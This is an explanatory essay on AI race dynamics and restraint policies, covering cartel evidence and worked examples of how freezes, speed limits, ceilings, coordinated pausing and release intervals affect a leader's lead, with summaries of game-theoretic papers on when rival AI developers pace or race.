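Small firms often do better outside a cartel in theory, but their behaviour has varied in practice. *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (Madio and Pignataro, 2022) lists cases from several industries. Small firms joined the rubber chemicals and zinc phosphate cartels voluntarily. Large firms pressed smaller ones to join the citric acid and graphite electrodes cartels. Small vitamin producers chose to stay out of the vitamins cartels, and the large members of the industrial tubes cartels left small firms out.

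Large firms can put considerable pressure on competitors. According to the European Commission, ABB's campaign against Powerpipe in the heating-pipe cartel included hiring away key employees, among them the managing director, with exceptional pay and conditions. Other cartels have paid outsiders. Madio and Pignataro cite research on German cement makers, who bribed outside competitors between 1991 and 2002, but only when they considered them a serious enough threat.

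Whether a cartel includes a small firm may therefore depend on how much harm that firm can do. Madio and Pignataro model a market with two large firms and a third whose capacity is limited. If the third firm is very small, the large ones prefer to leave it out, because they would have to cut their own output further to make room for it. If it is somewhat larger, a cartel of all three may be impossible to sustain. In that case, the third firm can make all three better off by announcing that it will not join, since the other two can then collude without it.

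These cases show that small firms can end up in any of these positions, but not how often each occurs. A small firm facing a fine also has an incentive to say that a larger one forced it to join.

An AI agreement might not be able to ignore small outsiders so easily. A small vitamin producer can take only as many customers as it can supply, but a small AI developer that kept advancing while the leaders paused could eventually overtake them. If its system were dangerous, the harm would not be limited to its market share.

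### How far this evidence reaches AI companies

The experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers decide which participants get which costs or capacities, which rules out many of the other differences that might explain how real firms behave. But the stakes are small. Participants in Fonseca and Normann's 2008 experiment earned about £16 for an hour's work. Davies and Olczak add that laboratories can't easily reproduce the trust and familiarity that real competitors build up over years. Senior people at AI companies often know each other well, and some have long-standing disputes, so their relationships could make agreement easier or harder.

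Participants in most of these experiments also knew much more than an AI company would. In the markets that Harrington and colleagues designed, everyone knew both firms' costs and saw every price after each period. Chat probably worked there partly because of this, so its success is a poor guide to whether AI companies could keep an agreement that allowed hidden training runs.

The experiments with announcements may be more relevant to AI executives' public statements. Saying that you support slowing down "if others do" is similar to announcing a price, but vaguer. If unequal pairs could not coordinate after exchanging exact prices, leading and lagging AI companies are unlikely to do so through interviews and open letters. They would probably have to negotiate the details directly, which raises antitrust questions for competitors.

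Real cartels involve large sums and experienced managers, and their records show that very unequal firms can reach agreements. These records can't show how likely such agreements are, because failed negotiations seldom leave a record. A handful of AI companies might resemble the 41 cartels that Davies and Olczak examined or the unknown number of groups that never agreed.

Like most of the theoretical models, the experiments kept each firm's costs and capacity fixed throughout. That makes them closest to a freeze, and none tested anything like a ceiling.

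## How freezes, speed limits and ceilings change a lead

In an invented example, the leader's best system scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 2 points a month, while the follower's scores 88 and gains 2.5. Without any restraint, the follower cuts the gap from 12 points to 6 in a year and catches up after two years. The table compares this case with four kinds of restraint that start today and last for at least a year.

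| Restraint | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Leader's lead | When the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 118 | 6 | Month 24 |
| Freeze | 100 | 88 | 12 | Not during the freeze |
| Speed limit of 1 point a month | 112 | 100 | 12 | Not under the limit |
| Ceiling at 106 | 106 | 106 | 0 | Month 7.2 |
| Pause by the leader alone | 100 | 118 | −18 | Month 4.8 |

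After a one-year freeze, the gap is still 12 points, twice what it would have been without it. If both companies then go back to their old speeds, the follower draws level in month 36 instead of month 24, so the freeze keeps the leader in front for an extra year. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' fear that a slowdown could entrench the frontier companies just as others are trying to catch up.

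The speed limit also leaves a gap of 12 points, but it makes the lead longer in time. At the permitted speed, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's current level, compared with 4.8 months at its normal speed.

The level of the limit matters too. A limit of 2 points a month wouldn't slow the leader, but it would stop the follower from catching up. If each company instead had to halve its own speed, the gap would shrink to 9 points after one year and the follower would catch up after four.

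Under the ceiling, the leader reaches 106 in month 3 and has to stop, and the follower arrives 4.2 months later. The lead would last longer under a higher ceiling. At 130, the leader would stop in month 15 and the follower would catch up in month 16.8. A ceiling at 148 or above would make no difference to the lead, because the follower would have caught up by the time the leader reached it.

A ceiling can also sit at or below the leader's present level. The 2026 essay *AI breakout time* distinguishes between freezing each company where it stands and letting laggards rise to the leader's level. In its example, laggards would close the gap in 4.8 months under the second rule. The essay favours a limit low enough that a rogue team would need two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Its author suspects that this would mean destroying the trained weights of GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, among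 other models, in which case the leader would lose capability it already had.

The leader does worst if it pauses alone, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that this makes the world no safer, because the others carry on. The economist Gan (2026) finds something similar in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three equal companies. When one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way. A common rule works much better, and it doesn't change any company's chance of winning, because they start level.

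The example assumes that each company moves at a steady speed whatever the other does, but followers learn from leaders. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts China four to eight months behind the United States, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. A follower that relies on the leader in this way would take longer than 7.2 months to reach the ceiling, so the leader would keep its advantage for longer.

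### Rules that slow companies unevenly

Many proposals are neither pure freezes nor pure ceilings, and their effect on a lead depends on which company they slow more.

One option from the AI Futures Project would make every company spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Since every company gives up the same share, the one with the most chips still has the most left for that work. The effect is probably similar to halving each company's speed in the example, in that the race slows down but whichever company was gaining ground keeps gaining it.

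*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for research, with a progressive tax below the cap. This would slow the companies with the most computing power first. Those companies may not have the best models, so a follower with more computing power could lose more than the leader.

The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. In the example, the leader's model from nine months ago scored 82 and the follower's scored 65.5. If the follower could pay to use the leader's old model, both companies would do their research with the same tool, and the leader would lose the benefit of its better one. The group also projects that, compared with minimum shares of computing power, the nine-month rule would allow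 faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, which should help the company behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a similar but shorter waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Other rules take effect only at a certain level of danger. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources into serving customers, building applications or making the automation safer. The leader would probably cross the threshold first, so the rule would initially work much like a ceiling.

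Unlike a cap on capability, a cap on risk lets a company with better safety methods go further. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to 1 percent existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Under such a rule, a leader might keep its whole lead if its safety work is strong, but could lose it if that work is weak.

Keeping risk low and staying ahead can conflict. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines a monthly risk cap with a deadline representing a country's lead over its rival, so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. In the paper's scenario, development can last at most 30 months. Meeting the cap takes at least 17.2 months of safety research, even if the company devotes all its computing power to it. The company can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive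 as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

The deadline is much tighter in the invented example. The leader could delay by at most 4.2 months and still reach 106 before the follower, or by at most 1.8 months and still reach 130 first.

These rules also differ in how easily outsiders could check them. According to Gan, inspectors of a complete pause would have to confirm that no computing power is being used to train or improve models. For a nine-month rule, they would need to know which model the researchers were using, and for a risk cap, they would have to estimate the danger. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest option, a temporary pause, as a stopgap. Governments could therefore introduce a pause more quickly than the other rules, and a pause tends to preserve the leader's position.

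### Terms that both companies would accept

A second invented example shows which agreements the two companies would join. Suppose that racing ends in disaster 20 percent of the time and any form of restraint cuts this to 5 percent. If a race doesn't end in disaster, the leader wins 70 percent of the time. Winning is worth 1 to a company, and losing or a disaster is worth 0.

Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the leader and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the follower. Each will join an agreement only if it expects to get at least that much from it.

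Suppose a freeze would raise the leader's chance of winning to 85 percent. It would be worth 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, to the leader but only about 0.14 to the follower, so the follower would refuse. A ceiling that gave each company an even chance would be worth 0.475 to each. That is nearly twice what the follower gets from racing, but the leader would refuse. Both agreements would therefore fail, even though either would cut the risk of disaster by three-quarters.

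A compromise is possible with the leader's share anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent. The leader needs at least 0.56/0.95, or about 59 percent, and the follower needs at least 0.24/0.95, or about 25 percent.

More generally, suppose that the probability of disaster is *r* in a race and *q* under restraint, and that the leader's chance of winning a race without disaster is *p*. An agreement that gives the leader a share *s* suits both companies if

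*p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*) ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)

The width of this range is (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), or about 16 percentage points here. The width depends on how much the agreement reduces the risk, while the leader's prospects in a race determine where the range lies. If racing carried a risk of only 10 percent, the range would shrink to between 66 and 72 percent. If restraint did not reduce the risk, the only acceptable share would be the 70 percent that the leader could expect from racing.

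The form of restraint matters less as the risk from racing grows. The leader would accept even the ceiling once that risk exceeds about 32 percent, and the follower would accept the freeze once it exceeds about 53 percent. This assumes that the companies agree about the risk, which they may not.

They could reach the range in several ways. A high ceiling would keep the leader in front for longer before the follower caught up, and a speed limit could let the follower close part of the gap. The companies could also keep the freeze and add a side payment. If the leader promised the follower between 12 and 31 percent of whatever it won, both would do better than by racing. But the follower would need some way to enforce that promise years later, after the leader had won.

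Much of the conflict comes from the assumption that second place is worth nothing. RAND, an American research organisation, describes one view in which rivals can invest and imitate, so an early lead erodes, and another in which artificial general intelligence may let a leader make its lead permanent. If the first view is right, coming second is less damaging. Suppose second place were worth 40 percent as much as first. The freeze would then be worth 0.466 to the follower, slightly more than the 0.464 it would get from racing, and the ceiling would be worth 0.665 to the leader, compared with 0.656 from racing. Both companies would accept either rule, so disputes over the form of restraint may partly be about what the winner gets.

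### Pauses triggered by dangerous capabilities

Some proposals leave the timing of a pause to safety tests. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and stops publishing related research.
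3. Other developers receive a warning and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds safety measures, often with outside help.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme could act as a freeze or a ceiling, depending on what counts as a similar model. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but leave the definition open. Suppose the leader's model fails when it reaches 106 in month 3, while the follower is at 95.5. If the rule covers all frontier models, both companies stop and the gap stays at 10.5 points. If it covers only models that score above 101, the follower can continue until month 5.2 and cut the gap to 5 points.

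The leader stops at step 2 and the follower at step 3, so the lead also shrinks by 2.5 points for every month the warning takes to arrive. It could shrink again when the pause ends, because Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to restart before the one whose model failed. If the follower restarted two months before the leader, it would gain another 5 points.

Who decides when to restart depends on the version of the scheme. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself under public pressure. Developers could instead sign a contract and decide together, or let a single auditor that tests all their models decide. In the last version, the law requires the tests and a regulator decides. Alaga and Schuett find the single auditor especially promising but think the law should eventually require developers to pause. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract,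 and warn that such a contract might break antitrust law.

Alaga and Schuett worry that companies could misuse the tests to trigger a pause dishonestly, a leader to delay its competitors or a follower to catch up. Who gains depends on which models count as similar and must pause. A leader gains from a false alarm that stops everyone, and a follower from one that stops only the most capable models. Alaga and Schuett recommend open testing and protection for whistleblowers, since a false alarm would probably require several teams to cooperate.

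The scheme also has the advantage of giving the leader a reason to share its safety methods, because a careless follower can halt the leader by building a model that fails. In an ordinary race, the leader would have more reason to keep those methods to itself.

### Minimum gaps between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a milder restriction, a minimum interval between one company's frontier releases. The interval would grow by perhaps two weeks after each release, until it reached a limit such as 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the extra time for safety tests and outside review. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so the rule would be fairly easy to check.

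The essay argues that Chinese companies would lose little, because a delay of a few weeks is small compared with the months by which they already trail. It also predicts that they would gain more than the leaders if everyone slowed down. That gain doesn't follow from the delay alone. If both companies in the first example release a model every month, a minimum interval of two months would halve their speeds, provided each release still brings the same improvement. After a year, the follower would trail by 9 points, compared with 6 in an open race.

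The follower gains if it releases models less often than the leader. If it already releases a model every two months, improving by 5 points each time, the rule slows only the leader, and the follower closes the gap in 8 months. If each release lengthens a company's own interval, a company that releases often will also reach the longest interval first.

But under a limit on releases, a leader could keep improving its models in private and use them to speed up its own research. Followers would have to wait longer for new models to copy, so the leader's actual lead might grow even if the gap between released models stayed the same. To work as a speed limit, the rule would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

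### When a leader opposes a freeze and a follower wants one

A freeze doesn't always favour the leader. If it stops training but lets companies buy chips, a follower can progress much faster after the freeze than before it. Suppose the follower builds up enough computing power during a one-year freeze to gain 4 points a month afterwards, while the leader still gains 2. The follower draws level six months after the freeze ends, in month 18 instead of month 24. The freeze shortens the leader's time in front if it raises the follower's later speed above 3 points a month.

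The leader can stockpile chips too, so the effect depends on which company adds more. The AI Futures Project calls this idle computing power "dry tinder" because it could fuel very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growing computing power also shortens the time others have to respond to cheating. Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who kept refining their methods on small models during a pause could produce a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

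A leader might also be unable to afford a freeze. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. During a freeze, a company could use the chips to serve more customers, but it might not find enough of them for models that had stopped improving. A smaller follower with fewer commitments, or a rich one with other businesses, could wait more easily.

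Followers may welcome a freeze if they are falling further behind. If the follower in the first example gained 1.5 points a month instead of 2.5, the gap would grow from 12 points to 18 in a year without restraint. A freeze that held the gap at 12 would therefore help the follower.

The same change can turn a failed agreement into a successful one. If the leader could expect to win 90 percent of races without disaster, racing would be worth 0.72 to it and only 0.08 to the follower. The freeze that gave the leader an 85 percent chance would still be worth about 0.81 and 0.14, so both companies would now accept it. The bargaining range for the leader's chance would run from about 76 to 92 percent. A follower that expected to lose ground would have a reason to hide this in negotiations, because the leader would offer it less if it knew.

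## A model in which the leader may wait for the follower

Restraint in an AI race can change who is ahead later, a possibility most cartel models leave out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a 2026 MIT Economics working paper by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, includes this effect. The two firms in its model care only about profit, and no contract or government restrains them. Even so, the leader sometimes does best by slowing down until the follower catches up, after which both advance together at a safe speed.

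The leader waits only under certain conditions, and it would earn more from a rule that kept it ahead. Its waiting therefore contradicts the idea that leaders resist any restraint that erases their lead less than it seems to.

### Capability, safety and danger

Each firm chooses how fast to raise its capability, from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (full speed). Full speed is the same for both firms, so the follower can catch up only if the leader slows down.

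Safety research advances at a constant speed that neither firm controls. Fudenberg and Koh use "safety threshold" to mean the highest level of capability that existing safety methods can handle. There is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms face roughly a 9 percent chance of disaster in a tenth of a time unit. The hazard depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it never falls as that distance grows. The follower's capability doesn't affect the hazard as long as the follower stays behind.

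| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| *A*₁, *A*₂ | Capability of the leader and the follower | 0.20 and 0.10 at the start |
| *a*₁, *a*₂ | Speed at which each firm raises its capability | Between 0 and 1 |
| *X* | Safety threshold | 0.20 at the start |
| *g* | Speed at which the safety threshold rises | 1/2 |
| *D* | Leader's distance above the threshold, *A*₁ − *X* | 0 at the start |
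| *G* | The lead, *A*₁ − *A*₂ | 0.10 at the start |
| λ(*D*) | Hazard at distance *D* | About 6.41 × *D* when *D* is positive |
| α | How strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit | 1 |
| *r* | Rate at which firms discount future profit | 3 |

The leader earns exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂) per unit of time and the follower earns exp(α*A*₂ − β*A*₁), where exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*. At the start of the example, the leader's profit is about 1.35 and the follower's is 1. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same speed.

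The time unit has no fixed length. With a discount rate of 3, profit one unit from now is worth only 5 percent as much as profit today. A company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year would place that little value only on profit about 30 years away, so the example illustrates the reasoning and isn't a forecast.

### Why a leader would give up its lead

Fudenberg and Koh call the central strategy pacing. A firm that is behind always races, meaning it moves at full speed. Firms that are level race until they reach the safety threshold and then move at the threshold's speed, *g*. If they are level but already above the threshold, they stop until it catches up, unless it is too far below them.

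The leader decides when to start waiting. If it is above the threshold, it stops until safety research reaches its level. It then moves at speed *g* while the follower keeps racing. Once the follower catches up, both move at speed *g*.

The follower has no reason to hold back during this time, because catching up raises its profit and its progress adds nothing to the danger while it is behind. The leader therefore has to choose between racing, which keeps its lead but takes it further above the threshold, and slowing down, which removes the danger but lets the follower catch up.

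Giving up the lead can be worthwhile because two firms that are level can both gain from pacing. If either pushed ahead, it would expose itself to disaster, and its rival would start racing to catch up.

The follower even has a strategic reason to hurry. If it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for the tie and might decide to race instead. A follower that showed restraint too early could therefore make the race more dangerous.

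### The two cutoffs

Suppose the firms start level at the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but the danger grows too. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger in a single number, the effective hazard *h*. It is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual hazard. For each unit of profit that a firm earns at the start, its total expected profit is

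- 1/(*r* − α + β + *h*) if both firms race
- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both firms pace

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). This cutoff is the extra profit growth firms get from racing together instead of pacing together.

A firm loses more when it slows down alone than when its rival slows down too. Slowing down alone reduces its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, while its rival's capability keeps rising as fast as before. When both slow down, each recovers (1 − *g*)β of that loss because its rival is also making less progress. The second cutoff is therefore higher, at (1 − *g*)α.

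| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

An outcome is stable here if neither firm could gain by changing its strategy while the other firm keeps its own. The results in the table cover strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety.

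Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety threshold gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With α at 2 and β at 1, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research also makes a race less dangerous, because the firms move away from the threshold more slowly, which weakens the incentive to pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing still becomes easier overall, assuming that each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the step before.

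Patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, since patient firms care more about the greater danger later. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience has no effect on which outcomes are stable. In the cartel models, by contrast, whether an agreement can last depends largely on patience.

### What the firms earn in the example

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, between its cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader starts at the safety threshold. If it slows to a speed of 1/2, its profit stays constant, because its own progress adds 1 to the profit's growth rate and the follower's progress subtracts 1. The follower's profit rises until the firms are level, 0.2 time units later.

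The table compares this with other arrangements. Each figure is a firm's total expected profit divided by its starting profit. Fudenberg and Koh report that a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down. The other figures follow from their formulas.

| What the firms do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows until they are level, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
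| Leader slows until they are level, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both move at the threshold's speed from the start | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Both stop permanently | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Slowing down raises the leader's payoff by 7 percent if the follower then paces too, but lowers it by 1.5 percent if the follower keeps racing. The leader should therefore wait if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to pace once they are level.

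The follower gains much more, about 36 percent if both firms eventually pace. This arrangement works like a ceiling that rises with safety research, because the leader has to stay at the threshold while the follower moves towards it.

The leader would do better under a speed limit that held both firms to the threshold's speed from the start. It would keep its lead and earn 0.400 instead of 0.370. The follower would earn less than under the rising ceiling but more than from racing. So the two firms prefer different kinds of restraint, which fits the claim about leaders and followers, but each prefers either kind to a race.

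However, a speed limit that preserved the lead would probably need an outside enforcer, while the rising ceiling can work without one. The follower could raise its payoff from 0.400 to 0.469 by ignoring the limit and catching up, without adding any danger. The leader could respond only by racing, which would hurt both firms.

A permanent freeze is the worst option in the table for both the follower and the leader. It forgoes all the capability growth that better safety methods would make possible. This might change if a freeze were temporary and safety research were further behind.

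### When the leader refuses to wait

A larger lead makes waiting less attractive, because the follower takes longer to catch up and the benefits of pacing together arrive later. In the example, waiting is worth 0.370 to a leader that is 0.1 ahead, but only 0.353 to one that is 0.2 ahead. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, the leader would earn more by racing forever than by starting to wait. At that point its profit is about 2.4 times the follower's.

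In that case, the speed limit would still be worth 0.400 to each firm, no matter how large the lead. A company far ahead might therefore reject a ceiling but accept a speed limit. Above the upper cutoff, however, a leader at the safety threshold waits regardless of the size of its lead.

The leader also refuses to wait if safety research is too far behind. In this model, the leader's existing system remains above the threshold after it stops, so disaster can still strike until safety catches up. During that time the leader forgoes growth and may be ruined anyway.

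With the numbers in the example, even two level firms would no longer stop and wait for safety once they were about 0.65 above the threshold. Stopping there would give them only a 7 percent chance of surviving until safety reached them, compared with 94 percent if they had stopped at 0.1. A firm with a lead gives up on waiting sooner, because it would also lose its lead by waiting. The incentive to stop disappears when the danger is greatest, so an agreement reached early is more likely to last.

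Between these cases, the leader may race for a while and then wait. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which safety advances at 0.9 and the effective hazard is about 0.202, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2. A leader already above the threshold does best to move slightly further ahead before it stops. An outsider who saw such a company speeding up could wrongly conclude that it would never agree to slow down.

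The result about distant safety depends on the source of the danger. In their companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using it. The danger then disappears as soon as both firms stop, but a firm that stops can never restart.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, both firms stop before ruin is certain. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it expected its rival's technology to stay where it was. Which version fits AI better depends on whether the main danger comes from training stronger systems or from running existing ones.

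### Hidden models make cheating pay

In the basic model, each firm always knows the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, after a delay *L*. Profits and danger also depend on deployed models. The two firms start level and have both been pacing.

A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) during the delay before its rival responds. The rival can then race too, but both firms have the same full speed, so the cheat keeps this lead permanently.

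The effect is clearest if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever a deployed model is above the threshold. The effective hazard is then also 0.9, as in the original example, and pacing is again worth 0.400.

| Delay before deployment | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Pacing can therefore last only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a limit exists whenever the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff and the hazard itself always stays below the upper cutoff. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is, because even a company that cheated and was never caught would lose more from the danger than it gained in profit. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is.

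These results only show when pacing is possible. Racing can still persist at any delay, even when the danger is high. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, so it has no reason to.

Firms might therefore want to reveal their internal progress before they deploy a model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. This would help a firm that wanted to pace but feared that its rival was secretly racing.

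Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that each firm would like to stop second, after it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by waiting for that confirmation, but it also loses little by stopping first, because its rival soon learns of the stop and can follow.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on trust. In one version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, an arrangement in which both firms stop immediately can break down as detection gets faster, then become possible again once detection is fast enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make cooperation harder. This result applies to irreversible stops, and companies that could restart might have less reason to wait for each other.

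### How much the model can explain about unequal companies

The firms in the basic model differ only in their starting capability. Their profits respond to capability in the same way, and they have the same top speed, discount rate and knowledge of the danger. The main results on permanent pacing also assume that the firms start level at the safety threshold. The model therefore isolates the effect of position well, but it leaves out differences in cost, computing power and belief.

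The equal top speeds matter most for the leader's decision, because a leader that races in this model keeps its lead forever and so gives up a permanent advantage by waiting. It would give up less if its lead were going to be short anyway, as recent leads in AI have been.

If strategies can depend on past conduct, the firms can also cooperate by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh show that both can earn more this way than by pacing. Their result assumes that the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and that the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α. The example's discount rate of 3 is too high, but a rate of 1.2 with a hazard of 0.6 would qualify.

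Neither firm holds a lasting lead under this arrangement. The arrangement is also more dangerous than pacing, because a firm that races from the threshold goes above it. The extra profit compensates the firms for the danger, but the model doesn't count harm to other people. So two AI companies could cooperate successfully and still take risks the public would reject.

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms are impatient enough, they race in every equilibrium that starts with a tie at the threshold, so other arrangements based on past conduct fail. With α = 2 and β = 1, this result requires the sum of the discount rate and the effective hazard to exceed 5.

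Fudenberg and Koh can also put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in some cases without assuming that the firms pace. This result requires safety research to advance at more than half of full speed and the discount rate to exceed α. Since disaster would ruin both firms, a firm that pauses can count on its rival to show some caution out of self-interest.

One later result allows the firms' profits to respond differently to capability. As long as the hazard stays within a certain limit, two firms that start level can pace permanently if and only if each always values pacing at least as much as racing. They enforce this by threatening to race forever if either departs from the agreed path.

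Suppose α is 2 for one firm and 3 for its rival, β is 1 for both, *g* is 1/2, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.400 to the first firm and racing 0.345. For the rival, which profits more from each advance, pacing is worth 0.500 and racing 0.526. The rival will race, so the first firm can't get the outcome it prefers. Polborn (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, using a different model in which the most reckless player alone determines which levels of dangerous activity can persist.

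A difference in beliefs could have the same effect. In the original example, a firm that thought the effective hazard was 0.4 instead of 0.9 would value racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400. It would therefore refuse to pace even if it were level with its rival and had no lead to protect.

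## Models of desperate followers, catch-up time and shared technology

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a follower that races to catch up adds no danger while it is behind. In other models, a follower can gamble by cutting back on safety for a better chance of winning, and everyone suffers if the gamble fails.

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, each unit of safety work lowers a team's performance by one unit, and the team with the best performance is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that when two rivals in such a race know each other's capability and think losing is as bad as a disaster, the follower does no safety work and the leader does only as much as its lead allows. If full safety is 1 and the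 leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

Most of the later models describe states. Some of their conclusions change when the players are companies.

### Why a distant follower may gamble

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two rival states would pause their work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once between pausing and racing. Racing is faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would harm both states. A state that pauses can still win, and would do so safely.

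A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs each state *C*. The leader is ahead by a capability gap Δ, and σ stands for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). The follower will pause alongside a leader that pauses if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ))*p* − 1

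The leader's condition is the same, with 1 − *p* in place of *p*. The table shows the lowest cost of disaster at which each state would pause, using the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Leader pauses if the follower does | Follower pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the follower races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
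| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 |

A follower that is 0.1 behind will therefore pause only if it thinks a disaster would be at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The further behind it is, the harder it is to persuade to pause. At a gap of 0.2, racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and creates a disaster risk of only about 6 percent, because a disaster can happen only if the follower wins. The follower gains about 4.6 percentage points of winning chance for each point of risk, compared with 2.6 when the states are level.

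A company with a large lead would probably win even if it paused, so it pauses more readily. At a gap of 0.2 and a disaster cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

When two states are evenly matched, neither would break a shared pause once the harm from a disaster reaches 1.6, but neither would stop racing alone until it reaches 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

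A larger prize makes both states less willing to pause, and it affects the follower more. If second place were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, a follower 0.1 behind would pause at a disaster cost of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Roussel and colleagues describe the follower as desperate and the leader as self-confident when both are sure that superintelligence is feasible and neither fears disaster enough. The word "desperate" fits their formulas, since a follower that expects to lose everything has little reason to be careful. The idea that confidence makes a leader race fits them less well. A larger lead always makes the leader more willing to pause, and a leader with a narrow lead races mainly because the follower might.

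Uncertainty (σ) makes a pause easier because a state gains less by cutting corners. At a gap of 0.1, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the follower's threshold from 2.8 to 1.2, and the cost at which the leader would pause regardless from 4.3 to 1.4. However, one of the two states always wins in this model, so σ represents luck in the race more than doubt about whether anyone can succeed.

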